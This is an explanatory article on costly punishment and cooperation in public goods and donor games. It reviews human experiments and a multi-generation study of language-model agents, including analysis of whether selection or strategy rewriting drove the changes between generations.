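# Costly punishment and cultural evolution of cooperation among language-model agents

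## The games, the punishment problem and what people do

Economists and biologists study cooperation with small games that people play for points or money. In each game, the group does best if everyone gives something up, but each player does best by keeping their own share while benefiting from what others give. Researchers have recently had language models play these games to test whether groups of AI agents can develop and sustain cooperation, and whether it helps if agents can punish those who give little. Some researchers also pass strategies from one set of agents to the next and track how behaviour changes. Most of the designs come from earlier experiments with people, and researchers can compare the agents' results with those from the original experiments.

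In these experiments, researchers run a language-model agent by writing out the rules as text, adding the history of play so far, and prompting the model for a move. A program extracts the move from the model's written reply and calculates the payoffs, and the results go into the next prompt. The agent has no memory beyond what the prompt contains. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, for example, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) gave each agent the rules and the goal of finishing with as many units of a resource as possible. In separate prompts, they had the agent write its own strategy and, on each of its turns to give, state how much it would donate.

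### The public goods game

In a public goods game every player starts with the same number of tokens and decides, at the same moment as the others, how many to put into a shared pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and splits it equally among all the players, including any who put in nothing. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, wrote the payoff of player i in one round as

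π_i = y − g_i + a × (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_n)

Here y is the number of tokens each player starts with, g_i is what player i contributes, n is the number of players, and a is what each player gets back for every token in the pool. The game is a dilemma when a is below 1 and n × a is above 1, because a token in the pool then returns less than one token to the person who gave it but more than one to the group.

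Fehr and Gächter used four players, 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4, and many later experiments kept those numbers. A return of 0.4 is equivalent to multiplying the pool by 1.6 and dividing it equally among the four players. If all four give everything, the pool holds 80 tokens and each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody gives anything, each player keeps 20. If three players give everything and the fourth free-rides by giving nothing, the pool holds 60 tokens and each player receives 24. The three contributors finish with 24, while the free-rider also keeps the original 20 and finishes with 44.

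A player earns 12 tokens more by keeping everything than by contributing everything, whatever the others do. If the other three contribute everything, the player earns 44 by keeping and 32 by contributing. If the other three keep everything, the player earns 20 by keeping and 8 by contributing. But if all four keep everything, each earns 20 instead of the 32 they would have earned if all had contributed.

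### The donor game and reputation

In a donor game, players meet in pairs and only one of them, the donor, makes a decision. The donor can pay a cost c to give the recipient a larger benefit b, or do nothing. The players then change partners, so the recipient gets no chance to repay that donor. In Vallinder and Hughes's version, the recipient receives twice what the donor gives up. If every donor gives, everyone grows richer over many rounds, but on any single turn the donor is better off giving nothing.

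Reputation can make giving worthwhile. Indirect reciprocity means helping someone because of how they treated others, so a player with a good record gets help from strangers. Unlike direct tit-for-tat between the same two players, it requires that other players can observe what a donor did and that reasonably accurate news of it reaches later donors.

The simplest way to keep such a record is an image score. A player's score goes up after helping and down after refusing, and a donor who follows the rule helps anyone whose score is above some threshold. Refusing saves the donor c but loses them a later benefit b if the next donor knows their record, which happens with probability q. Free-riding therefore leaves a donor worse off when qb > c. If the recipient gets twice what the donor gives, b is 2c, so donors have to know the record more than half the time for this condition to hold.

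Image scoring can hold off free-riders, but Vallinder and Hughes describe a weakness identified in earlier theory. When there are no free-riders, players who ignore scores and help everybody earn exactly as much as image scorers, so they can become common by chance. Free-riders can then return and exploit them. Image scoring also penalizes the players who enforce it. Any refusal to help lowers a donor's score, even if the recipient is a known free-rider, so image scorers risk a loss that players who help everybody avoid.

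The solution is to judge donors by whom they refuse as well as whether they refuse. Theorists have found eight kinds of norm that can keep cooperation stable when reputations can only be good or bad. All eight include justified refusal, which means that donors should refuse to help recipients with a bad reputation, and donors in good standing keep that standing when they do. These norms require more information, because people must know the reputation of the player who was refused as well as the fact of the refusal. This information is harder to get in large populations and sparse networks, and getting it depends on how honestly people gossip.

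### Paying to punish

In the donor game a player can punish a free-rider just by keeping the gift. In a public goods game that does not work, because a contributor who stops giving hurts the other contributors along with the free-rider. Experimenters therefore often add a second stage. Once everyone has seen what the others gave, each player may pay tokens to take a larger number away from any other player. This is costly punishment. A common price is one token spent for three tokens removed, so that

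final payoff = first-stage payoff − tokens spent on punishing − 3 × tokens that others spent on punishing this player

If the contributors spend five tokens between them to punish the free-rider who has 44, the free-rider loses 15 and finishes with 29, which is less than the 32 that contributing everything would have brought. But if one contributor spends all five tokens, that player finishes with 19, while the other two stay at 24 and benefit just as much if the free-rider behaves better next time. Those two are second-order free-riders, players who cooperate but leave the cost of punishing to others. Punishment is therefore itself a public good, and players have an incentive to free-ride on it, just as they do with the original contributions.

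Sigmund's 2007 review, *Punish or perish*, split the evolutionary side of the problem into two riddles, how punishment gets started and how it persists. A few punishers in a population of free-riders have to punish nearly everyone and ruin themselves. A population full of punishers can keep free-riders out, but it cannot keep out players who contribute and never punish. These players save money whenever a free-rider turns up, so they spread until too few punishers remain, and then free-riders replace both groups. Punishing the non-punishers raises the same problem because it is also costly, and experiments had found no evidence that people do it.

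Theorists have proposed several solutions. One is that people tend to copy the majority, which sustains punishment where it is already common but works against it where it is rare. Another is to let players opt out of the game. Joining then becomes less attractive when there are many free-riders, and a few cooperators who punish can start again. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in a 1992 model that punishment can sustain cooperation, or almost any other behaviour, in sizable groups.

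### What people do

If all players care only about their own earnings and know this of each other, the option to punish should make no difference. Nobody would pay to punish, so nobody would fear punishment and nobody would contribute. Fehr and Gächter tested this with 112 students in early 1996 and published the results in the *American Economic Review* in 2000. Each student played ten rounds with the option to punish and ten without it, in an order that varied between sessions. Some students stayed in the same group of four throughout, while the others changed groups at random every round. The experimenters also shuffled the order of contributions on the screen so that nobody could follow one person's behaviour from round to round.

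Without punishment, contributions fell. In the last round, students gave an average of 1.9 of their 20 tokens in changing groups and 3.2 in fixed groups. With punishment, the averages were 12.3 and 18.2. In the fixed groups, 82.5% of players gave all 20 tokens in the final round with punishment, while 53% of the same players gave nothing in the final round without it. Contributions changed as soon as the rules did. Fehr and Gächter also found that punishment fell mostly on those who gave less than the rest of their group, and that it grew with the gap. Instead of following the one-for-three rule, each punishment point took away a tenth of the target's earnings from that round. A player in a fixed group who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 points on average, which took away roughly two thirds of that round's income.

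Without punishment, contributions fall. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, traced the decline to people who are willing to cooperate if others do but prefer to give a little less than the others. In a group of such people, the average contribution falls even if hardly anyone set out to exploit the rest.

Fehr and Gächter ran a second experiment, published in 2002, in which no two players met more than once. People still punished free-riders, even though they could not benefit if the free-riders later contributed more. According to Sigmund, contributions fell over six rounds without punishment and rose over six rounds with it, though average income was usually lower in the rounds with punishment.

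These players were mostly students in western Europe, and results differ elsewhere. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same experiment with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, including Boston, Melbourne, Minsk, Muscat and Chengdu. They kept the four players, the 20 tokens and the return of 0.4, held each group together for ten rounds, and let each token spent on punishment remove three from the punished player. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 29% of the endowment in Athens to 90% in Boston. The option raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. In Melbourne the average went from 4.9 tokens without punishment to 14.1 with it, while in Athens it went from 6.4 to 5.7.

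The reason is whom people punished. Players everywhere punished free-riders, and the cities differed only modestly in how hard they did so. They differed far more in antisocial punishment, which Herrmann and colleagues measured as any punishment of someone who had contributed at least as much as the punisher. Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions (a rank correlation of −0.90). Revenge explains part of it, because people who were punished in one round did more antisocial punishment in the next. It was also more common in countries where the rule of law is weak and where people more readily excuse tax evasion or fare dodging. Sixteen groups of students are a narrow base for conclusions about whole countries, but they show that the same game with the same price of punishment can support cooperation in one population and fail to support it in another.

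In all these experiments the researchers decided whether punishment was possible. In a 2006 experiment, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let the players decide. 84 people played 30 rounds in groups of twelve. At the start of each round, every player chose between two communities, then played a public goods game with the others who had chosen the same one. One community had no sanctions, and the other was a sanctioning institution, whose members could reward or punish one another. Each token spent on punishment took three tokens from the recipient, and each token spent on reward gave the recipient one. The experiment is also the first chapter of Gürerk's *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (2007).

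Only 36.9% of players chose the sanctioning institution at first. Average first-round earnings were 38.1 with sanctions and 44.4 without, mostly because the early members punished free-riders so heavily. From the fifth round on, high contributors in the sanctioning institution earned more than free-riders outside it. By the last round, 92.9% of players were in the sanctioning institution and gave an average of 19.4 of their 20 tokens, while the few who stayed outside gave nothing.

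Newcomers would have earned the most by second-order free-riding, which meant contributing to avoid punishment but leaving the punishing to others. Perhaps more surprisingly, 62.9% of those who moved in started punishing straight away, as the members around them did. As free-riding died out, there was little left to punish, and contributors who punished ended up less than 2% poorer than those who did not. The disadvantage that looks fatal in theory had therefore almost disappeared. In a further experiment, Gürerk found that early cooperation declined over time in a community with rewards alone.

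The result has replicated fairly well. In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories, and the results met all their criteria for a replication in five of them. In Oxford, only 63.9% of the players chose the sanctioning institution in the last round. In Oxford and Warsaw, members of the sanctioning institution contributed far more than outsiders but did not earn significantly more.

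### When punishment destroys more than it gains

A group can contribute a great deal and still end up poorer than if nobody had been able to punish, because punishment destroys tokens. Each token spent on punishment is lost, along with the three it removes from the punished player. In the four-player example, the five tokens of punishment that make free-riding unprofitable therefore destroy 20 tokens in total. Full cooperation produces 48 more tokens per round than no cooperation.

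Botelho, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *Endogenous choice of institutional punishment mechanisms to promote social cooperation*, reanalysed Fehr and Gächter's data and found that punishment lowered players' total earnings. In the changing groups of the 2000 study, it lowered them by 12.5% when the punishment rounds came second and by 17% when they came first. In the 2002 study the loss was about 15%. Botelho and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which people played in pairs for ten rounds under each set of rules and voted on the rules for one last round with ten times the stakes. Support for punishment was lowest where it had cost the most. No group had a majority for it when no two players could meet twice, and only one group in nine did when players might meet again by chance.

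The two experiments offered people different choices, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Gürerk's. Botelho and colleagues had people vote once, after a short and mostly costly experience of the game. Gürerk's players could switch communities every round for 30 rounds, see what members of both communities earned, and join after the early members had already borne the losses from the heaviest punishment. The outcome then depends heavily on how long a group lasts and who bears the losses of the first rounds.

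Fehr and Williams (2018), in *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation*, accepted that punishment can be wasteful and looked for conditions that would prevent the waste. In their experiment, groups of nine to twelve people chose among four institutions in each of 20 rounds. One had no punishment and one had ordinary peer punishment. In the third, each member first stated how much everyone ought to contribute, and all members saw the average before deciding what to contribute. The fourth had the same step, but only an elected judge could punish, and the members shared the cost.

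Almost nobody chose ordinary peer punishment, the version used in most earlier experiments. After a few rounds, roughly 45% of players were in the group with peer punishment and a stated norm, and about 55% were in the group with a judge. From the first round, both groups did at least slightly better than the group without punishment, although the difference for peer punishment was only marginally significant. When Fehr and Williams removed the option to state a norm, peer punishment became less efficient and its share of players fell to 30%. Earlier work had found that stating a norm had no effect where nobody could punish. Peer punishment seems to be worthwhile when cooperative people can find each other and agree beforehand on what contribution is too low.

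### Cultural evolution with prompted agents

The newcomers who took up punishing on arrival were picking up a local custom, and a custom can spread or die out without any single player planning it. Cultural evolution is the study of such changes, where culture means any information that people pass on socially and that can affect what they do. Vallinder and Hughes take from the biologist Richard Lewontin three conditions under which culture evolves. These are variation in beliefs and behaviour within the population, transmission by teaching, imitation or language, and selection, which means that some behaviours are more likely to spread than others, for instance because they are more useful or because people with prestige practise them.

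A population of prompted agents can meet all three conditions without any change to the model. Agents differ because they run on different models or start from different prompts, and even one model given the same prompt several times can write different strategies. Transmission happens when one agent's text ends up in another agent's prompt. Vallinder and Hughes argue that outside the laboratory, selection would come from users and companies who keep the agents that do their job well and replace the others. In an experiment, the researchers select the agents themselves. They let a generation of agents play, discard those that earned least, and show the survivors' strategies to the replacements.

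This copying is less exact than genetic inheritance, because a new agent reads several strategies and writes its own. The wording can drift whether or not the old strategy did well. Selection by earnings also does not favour cooperation in itself. In the four-player example, the free-rider has 44 tokens and the contributors have 24 each, so an experimenter who keeps the richest players keeps the free-rider. Cooperative strategies can survive this selection only if they make free-riders poorer, either by refusing them help or by paying to punish them.

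## A donor game played over ten generations

In December 2024, Vallinder and Hughes published the experiment that opened this line of research. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google and GPT-4o from OpenAI in the donor game. All three models are now several versions old. With the same rules and prompts, most of the Claude groups became more generous over the generations, the Gemini groups' generosity rose and fell, and the GPT-4o groups started out stingy and became stingier.

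### How a generation works

A generation consists of 12 agents that run on the same model and start with 10 units each. In every round the program pairs six donors with six recipients. Each donor chooses how much to give up, and its recipient gets twice that amount. Donors and recipients switch roles each round, so each agent takes each role six times over 12 rounds. The agents know these rules and know that the best-performing half will survive to the next generation, but they don't know how many rounds there are.

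Before play starts, each agent reasons briefly about what might work and then writes its strategy in one sentence. The strategies differ because Vallinder and Hughes ran the models at a temperature of 0.8. Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely next word.

When an agent decides on a gift, its prompt contains its strategy, both players' current resources and a short record of past behaviour, called a trace. Suppose Ann is about to give to Bob. She sees only one of Bob's own decisions, which is what share of his resources he gave away in the previous round, and to whom. If he gave to Carol, Ann also sees what Carol gave in the round before that, and what Carol's recipient gave one round earlier still. The trace is empty in the first round and reaches its full three steps in the fourth.

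If Bob gave Carol nothing, Ann can use Carol's record to judge whether his refusal was justified. Vallinder and Hughes chose this trace as the least information that would allow a norm of justified refusal to develop. A full history would have contained more information, but the models they tried could not use it.

After the last round, the six richest agents survive and keep their strategies, and six new agents replace the others. Each new agent reads the survivors' strategies and final scores, and must modify this advice to form its own strategy. Everyone then starts again from 10 units. Agents who receive in the last round have an advantage over those who give, so each generation plays the game twice, and every agent receives last in one of the two games. The average of the two scores decides who survives.

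Vallinder and Hughes continued this for ten generations and did five runs with each model. A run cost $10.21 with Claude, $6.90 with GPT-4o and $0.09 with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Flash was a far cheaper kind of model than the other two, so its results are weak evidence about Google's larger models of the time.

### Why small differences in giving make large differences in score

The measure of cooperation is the average number of units per agent after the last round. This score does not rise in proportion to generosity. Vallinder and Hughes give only the maximum score, 30,720; the other figures in this part are calculated from the rules of the game.

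Suppose that everyone always gives away the same share d of what they have. In one round, a donor with a units and a recipient with b units go from

(a, b) to ((1 − d)a, b + 2da)

and then they swap roles. It makes no difference who meets whom, because all donors have the same amount and so do all recipients. At d = 50%, a donor with 10 units goes down to 5 and the recipient goes up to 20. In the next round, the agents with 20 units give away 10 and the agents with 5 go up to 25. The average has risen from 10 to 17.5 in two rounds. After 12 rounds, the agents have:

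| Share everyone gives | Average | Received in the last round | Gave in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20% | 37 | 43 | 31 |
| 40% | 172 | 233 | 110 |
| 50% | 394 | 577 | 211 |
| 60% | 931 | 1,464 | 398 |
| 80% | 5,413 | 9,696 | 1,130 |
| 100% | 30,720 | 61,440 | 0 |

A group that gives 60% ends up with more than twice as much as a group that gives 50%. This is compound growth. After the first few rounds, wealth grows each round by a factor of about

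d + √(d² − d + 1)

which is 1.37 at 50%, 1.47 at 60% and 2 at 100%. The gap between 1.37 and 1.47 looks small, but it compounds over 12 rounds. The score therefore magnifies small differences in generosity, especially among groups that already give a lot. The last two columns also show why each generation had to play twice. At 50%, an agent who receives last ends up with almost three times as much as one who gives last, even though they behaved identically.

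### Results for the three models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose average score improved over the ten generations. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no clear trend, and GPT-4o's score declined slightly from a very low start. The scores differed so much that Vallinder and Hughes had to plot them on different scales, which go up to 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o. In *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, a January 2025 interview with both researchers on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host put Claude at roughly 3,000 to 5,000 units and Gemini at a few hundred.

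On these numbers, Claude scored about a hundred times as high as GPT-4o, but most of that ratio comes from compounding. If every agent in a group gave the same share, the successful Claude groups' scores of 3,000 to 5,000 would correspond to giving about 73% to 79%, the Gemini groups' scores of 200 to 600 to about 42% to 55%, and the GPT-4o groups' scores below 40 to no more than about 21%. The agents actually gave unequal shares, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that the successful Claude groups gave around four times as large a share as the GPT-4o groups and less than twice as large a share as the Gemini groups. The models rank in the same order by share as by score, but the differences are much smaller. Even Claude's score of 5,000 units was only a sixth of the maximum.

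Results varied across the five runs of each model. GPT-4o's score fell slightly in all five. The score rose for a while in several Gemini runs and then collapsed. Claude developed strong cooperation in three runs but not in the other two, even though the model, rules and prompts were identical. Those runs differed at the start only in the strategies the first 12 agents happened to write.

The average gift in the first generation was 44% and 47% of the donor's resources in the two Claude runs that failed, and 50%, 53% and 54% in the three that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group whose initial generosity is below some threshold will end up refusing to give to one another.

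A threshold is plausible. Under many of Claude's early strategies, the donor roughly matches what the recipient and earlier donors gave, so a low start leads to more low giving. But the evidence is thin. The two runs that failed were the two lowest starters of the five, which would happen one time in ten even if first-generation giving were unrelated to success. Vallinder and Hughes plotted ten more Claude runs with the same settings but gave first-generation averages only for the original five. A better test would be to start many groups at chosen levels of giving, say from 40% to 60%, and see where they end up.

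They also followed the best run of each model more closely. Average giving rose by 4.35% per generation in the Claude run and 1.23% in the Gemini run, and fell by 1.65% in the GPT-4o run. The design cannot rule out a rewriting bias, so these results do not establish that giving rose because generous agents earned more and passed on their strategies. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*.

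### How the strategies changed

The strategies became longer and more complicated, Claude's most of all. One of its first-generation agents started by giving 40%. After that it gave the average of the three gifts in the trace, but never less than 10% or more than 70%.

An agent in the tenth generation started by giving 62%. After that, it took a weighted average of the gifts in the trace, weighting the recipient's own gift at 76%, the next at 19% and the last at 5%, and added 19 percentage points. It kept its gifts between 28% and 89%, but gave a reduced amount, with a minimum of 25%, to a recipient who had given less than 24%. The strategy also included small random adjustments, a slight increase every seven rounds and a bonus for the final 14% of rounds. The bonus never applied because the agents did not know how many rounds were left.

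The 19 points are probably the most important part of this strategy. An agent that follows it gives more than it saw others give, until it reaches the cap. If everyone in a group did this, giving would climb from 62% to 89% within a few rounds. The penalty for free-riders is fairly mild. Someone who gave nothing would still receive a quarter of the donor's resources, doubled, while a generous recipient could get 89%.

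GPT-4o's strategies, by contrast, became less generous. A first-generation agent started by donating 20%. It raised its donation by 10% if the recipient had given more than half and lowered it by 10% if the recipient had given less, but never gave less than 10%. A tenth-generation agent started at 6%. It raised its donation by 7% if anyone in the trace had given more than 50%, lowered it by 4% if anyone had given less than 25%, and kept it between 6% and 42%.

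If everyone in a group follows that later strategy, giving can never rise. The strategy caps gifts at 42%, but agents become more generous only after seeing a gift of more than 50%. Everyone therefore keeps giving 6%, and 10 units grow to about 14 over 12 rounds. Another of GPT-4o's tenth-generation strategies also fails to sustain cooperation when everyone follows it. It starts at 6% too, but gives nothing to recipients whose trace averages below 25%, so a group of such agents would stop giving in the second round.

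Gemini's strategies contained hardly any numbers. In the first generation, an agent started with a "moderate" gift and adjusted it to the recipient's recent behaviour. By the tenth, the strategy had added a "dynamic forgiveness factor" and gave less weight to the earlier donor. These strategies left much of each turn's decision to the model, which could be one reason the Gemini runs were so unstable.

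### Changing the multiplier and the trace

Vallinder and Hughes repeated the experiment with gifts multiplied by 1.5 and by 3 instead of 2. Again, Claude's cooperation rose over the generations, Gemini's changed little and GPT-4o's fell. Scores are not comparable across multipliers, because the maximum is about 1,081 units with a multiplier of 1.5 and more than 3.5 million with a multiplier of 3.

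There is no theoretical reason to expect a different pattern here. The next donor always sees the last gift, so q in the image-scoring condition qb > c is 1 until the final round. The condition then holds for any multiplier above 1, so cooperation based on reputation is possible at all three.

The length of the trace made more difference. When donors saw only the recipient's last gift, Claude's improvement over the generations was weaker and Gemini's disappeared. So the longer trace helped. The agents may have used it to tell justified refusals from selfish ones, or they may just have learned more about how generous the group was in general and adjusted to that.

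The printed strategies support the simpler reason. In the example of Ann, Bob and Carol, a norm of justified refusal would have Ann forgive Bob for giving Carol little if Carol was stingy. The tenth-generation Claude strategy doesn't follow this norm. If Bob gave less than 24%, Ann cuts her gift whatever Carol did. If he gave more, a low gift from Carol lowers the weighted average, so Ann gives Bob less. The other two tenth-generation Claude strategies that Vallinder and Hughes printed also count earlier donors' generosity in the recipient's favour.

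Hughes reached a similar view from preliminary experiments. He told The Cognitive Revolution that Claude seemed to penalize agents equally whether they had refused to donate to a free-rider or were free-riding themselves. He hoped that reasoning models would do better.

Later work gives only limited support for that hope. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) describes a test, run between September and December 2025, in which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had to approve or disapprove of players' actions. With a basic prompt, both models judged by image scoring and disapproved even of justified refusals. In *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation in several games, recent models cooperated slightly less when they got information about the history behind a co-player's past behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash had cooperated more with such information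 in the donor game. The games and the wording also differed, so it is hard to say whether the models have changed or the longer trace only helps in a particular form.

### Adding costly punishment

In another set of runs, donors also had the option to spend x units to take 2x units away from the recipient. The prompt described this option and included the sentence "Bear in mind that others may punish you too."

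Costly punishment goes further than refusing to give, because it takes away what the recipient already has. Each unit an agent spends on punishment here removes two from the recipient, fewer than the three usually removed in experiments with people. The group therefore loses three units in total, and the loss grows over time because those units can no longer double in later gifts.

| Model | Encounters with punishment | Change in average score |
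|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | Rose |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | Fell substantially |
| GPT-4o | 1.65% | Changed little |

Gemini's loss is the easiest to explain. Its agents punished in about one encounter in seven, and each time they destroyed resources that the group could have multiplied. Vallinder and Hughes report how often agents punished but not whom, so it is unclear whether Gemini's agents punished free-riders, as people in Boston mostly did, or also generous players. They may not have been enforcing any norm. Only the richest half survives, so an agent can improve its chances by giving up one unit to remove two from a rival, even though both end up poorer.

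Claude's gain is harder to explain, because its agents almost never punished. Each game had 72 encounters (six pairs playing 12 rounds), so two games per generation over ten generations and five runs make 7,200 encounters. Claude's agents punished in 0.06% of them, or about four times. If the percentage covers only one of the two games in each generation, they punished about twice. Based on all 7,200 encounters, Gemini's agents punished roughly 1,000 times and GPT-4o's roughly 120 times.

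Vallinder and Hughes conclude that Claude can use costly punishment to reach higher scores. But agents punished only four times in five runs, which cannot have raised scores directly. Hardly any agent would have experienced punishment, and four instances could not have made ten generations of free-riders poorer. If the option to punish helped Claude, it must have worked mainly through what the agents read in their prompts.

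Deterrence could still have been the cause, since a threat can work without being carried out. Claude's agents may have read that others could punish them, concluded that being stingy was risky, and given more. But they would have had to fear a punishment that almost never happened, whereas the threat to Fehr and Gächter's students was real.

The added text may instead have made Claude more generous without Claude weighing any risks. A mention of punishment may make a model treat the game as a matter of fairness and rules, and so write a more generous strategy from the start. If there is a threshold somewhere between 47% and 50%, giving a few percentage points more in the first generation could be enough to turn a failing group into a successful one.

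Some evidence suggests that wording alone can change how models play. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a public goods game in which the same costly sanction was given four different names. With a 32-billion-parameter model, average contributions in the final round were 7.98 when the sanction was called punishment, 7.50 when it was called a deduction, 5.87 for points and 5.49 for a fee, compared with 8.01 when there was no sanction. The gap between punishment and a fee (2.49) was larger than the gap between a deduction and no sanction (0.51). None of the names raised contributions above the level without a sanction, so this result makes a wording effect in Claude more believable but doesn't show that it would increase cooperation.

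The gain could also be chance. Vallinder and Hughes found that more Claude runs improved substantially with punishment than without it, but they had only five runs in each condition, and the runs still varied widely. Three of the five Claude runs in the original game succeeded. If each run had a 60% chance of success with or without punishment, four or more out of five would succeed about a third of the time. Because wealth compounds, a single run can also reach 5,000 units instead of staying near zero, which would raise the average of five runs by about 1,000.

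Chance can explain the gain, and these runs give no particular reason to prefer deterrence as the explanation. A larger experiment could separate the two. Researchers could run dozens of groups per condition, vary how much each unit spent on punishment takes away, and include a version in which the prompt mentions punishment but spending units on it has no effect. If Claude gave just as much in that version, the prompt's wording would explain the gain. At about $10 a run in 2024, 100 runs would have cost only around $1,000.

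### Limits and later models

Vallinder and Hughes list several limits of their experiment. Real companies don't replace half of all agents at fixed moments, and real agents will often meet agents that run on other models. The experiment covers only one game, which may be more common in one model's training data than in another's. They also did not search widely for prompts that might bring out more cooperation. They do claim that the results disprove the idea that all language models can evolve human-like cooperation, since one failing model is enough to disprove it and GPT-4o failed in all five runs. They add that more cooperation isn't always better, because agents that represent competing firms could cooperate to fix prices.

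In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Vallinder described some informal tests of different prompts. When he explicitly told the models to cooperate, they did. Softer hints, such as a reminder that others will return a favour, had surprisingly little effect on GPT-4o. Giving every agent a personality chosen to encourage cooperation made GPT-4o give much more, but he never got it to improve from one generation to the next. This suggests that a prompt can set how much a model gives without producing the upward trend seen in Claude.

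Vallinder also tried a mixed group, with four agents from each model in the first generation and two new ones from each in every later generation. It scored only slightly higher than GPT-4o alone, and its scores declined a little over time. His explanation was that the GPT-4o agents did well at first by taking advantage of the generous agents, which then adapted and gave less. He expected that one or two GPT-4o agents would do badly in an established Claude group because the others would refuse to give to them, but he had not tested this. If the mixed result holds up, Claude's cooperation depends heavily on playing with other Claude agents.

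*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a paper on gossip among agents, makes two further criticisms. The first is that the program gives every donor an accurate record of past behaviour, which agents outside a laboratory would rarely have. This is a fair point, and it means the experiment skips the problem of getting honest information about strangers. The second is that cooperation is not an equilibrium, because the game has a fixed number of rounds. The last donors gain nothing by giving, so the donors before them have no reason to build a reputation, and so on back to the first round. That reasoning matters less here, because the agents knew the game would end but not when.

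The biggest gap is that, as of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of this donor game with models from 2025 or 2026, although the code is public and Hughes invited others to try newer models. A programmer who goes by CakeCrusher rebuilt the experiment with OpenAI's software tools in an undated code repository, *cultural_evolution*, and posted charts from a single run with the original settings. One run with an unnamed model can't confirm or contradict the original findings.

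The closest later experiments use other games. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) covers newer models from the same three companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini. The models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players meet many times and can return each other's cooperation directly. The results leaned towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. This does not show that the newer models would do well in the donor game, because returning a known partner's cooperation is easier than helping a stranger based on their reputation.

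*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) is closer in one respect, because successful strategies spread through the population. It includes small, cheap models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. When groups were larger, populations tended to drift towards selfish strategies that left everyone worse off.

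## Whether selection or rewriting drives the change between generations

In Claude's best run of the donor game, average giving rose from one generation to the next. Selection could explain this rise if generous agents earned more, survived and passed on their strategies. But giving could also rise even if generosity had no effect on survival, because the model may write new agents' strategies to be more generous than the ones it has just read, whether or not those did well. Even a small rewriting bias of this kind can add up over ten generations, since half the group is replaced each time.

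If selection drove the rise, the Claude group had norms that made free-riders poorer, and those norms should give the group some protection if a stingy agent joins. If rewriting drove it, the group may have had no such protection, and letting another model write the new strategies could reverse the rise.

### Splitting the change in two

Suppose that M is the average gift in one generation, as a percentage of the donor's resources. S is the average among the agents that survive it, and N is the average among the newcomers who join them. The next generation is half survivors and half newcomers, so its average is (S + N)/2. Subtracting M gives

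change in average giving = (S − M) + (N − S)/2

The term S − M is the part due to selection, and (N − S)/2 is the part due to rewriting. If M is 50, S is 52 and N is 56, the next generation gives 54% on average. Selection accounts for 2 of the 4 points, because the survivors gave 2 points more than their generation as a whole. Rewriting accounts for the other 2, because the newcomers gave 4 points more than the survivors and make up half the group. Other invented numbers show how misleading the total can be:

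| M | S | N | From selection | From rewriting | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52 | 56 | +2 | +2 | +4 |
| 50 | 49 | 57 | −1 | +4 | +3 |
| 50 | 48 | 52 | −2 | +2 | 0 |

Giving can rise even though the stingier agents survive, and it can stay flat while selection and rewriting pull in opposite directions.

Vallinder and Hughes do not use this formula. It follows from their rule for replacing agents, and it assumes that survivors keep their strategies, as they do in the donor game. It is a special case of the Price equation, which biologists use to separate selection from changes that happen during transmission. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, writes the equation as

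w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is a trait, w is fitness, and a bar marks an average. The covariance measures the tendency of fitter individuals to have more of the trait. The last term is the average change between parent and offspring, weighted by the parent's fitness. In the donor game, z is how much an agent gives. Each survivor counts as having two descendants, itself and one newcomer, and each discarded agent has none. Average fitness is then 1 and the covariance is S − M. The last term is (N − S)/2, because one of each survivor's two descendants is an exact copy.

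A survivor that keeps its strategy may still change how much it gives, because most of these strategies respond to what other agents gave. If generous newcomers lead the survivors in the first example to give 54% instead of 52%, the group's average becomes 55%. The extra point comes from the survivors' response to the newcomers, which neither term covers. The newcomers' own giving also depends on whom they meet, so N doesn't measure only the strategies they wrote.

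### What the donor-game figures show

The changes per generation in each model's best run (+4.35% for Claude, +1.23% for Gemini and −1.65% for GPT-4o) combine the effects of selection and rewriting, and many different splits between the two could produce them. Suppose Claude's average gift is 60% and the 4.35% is relative to that level. The rise is then 2.6 points. It could come from rewriting alone, if newcomers gave 5.2 points more than survivors, or from selection alone, if survivors gave 5.2 points more than the discarded agents.

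The evidence for selection is thin. The more generous agents survived in six of ten generations in the Claude run and two of ten in the GPT-4o run. If survival were unrelated to giving, they would survive in about five generations out of ten. They would do so in six or more about 38% of the time, and in two or fewer about 5% of the time. These figures are rough because the calculation assumes generations are independent and ignores the size of the differences. Still, the evidence that selection worked against generosity among the GPT-4o agents is stronger than the evidence that it favoured generosity among the Claude agents. Vallinder and Hughes call the selection effect in Claude quite weak.

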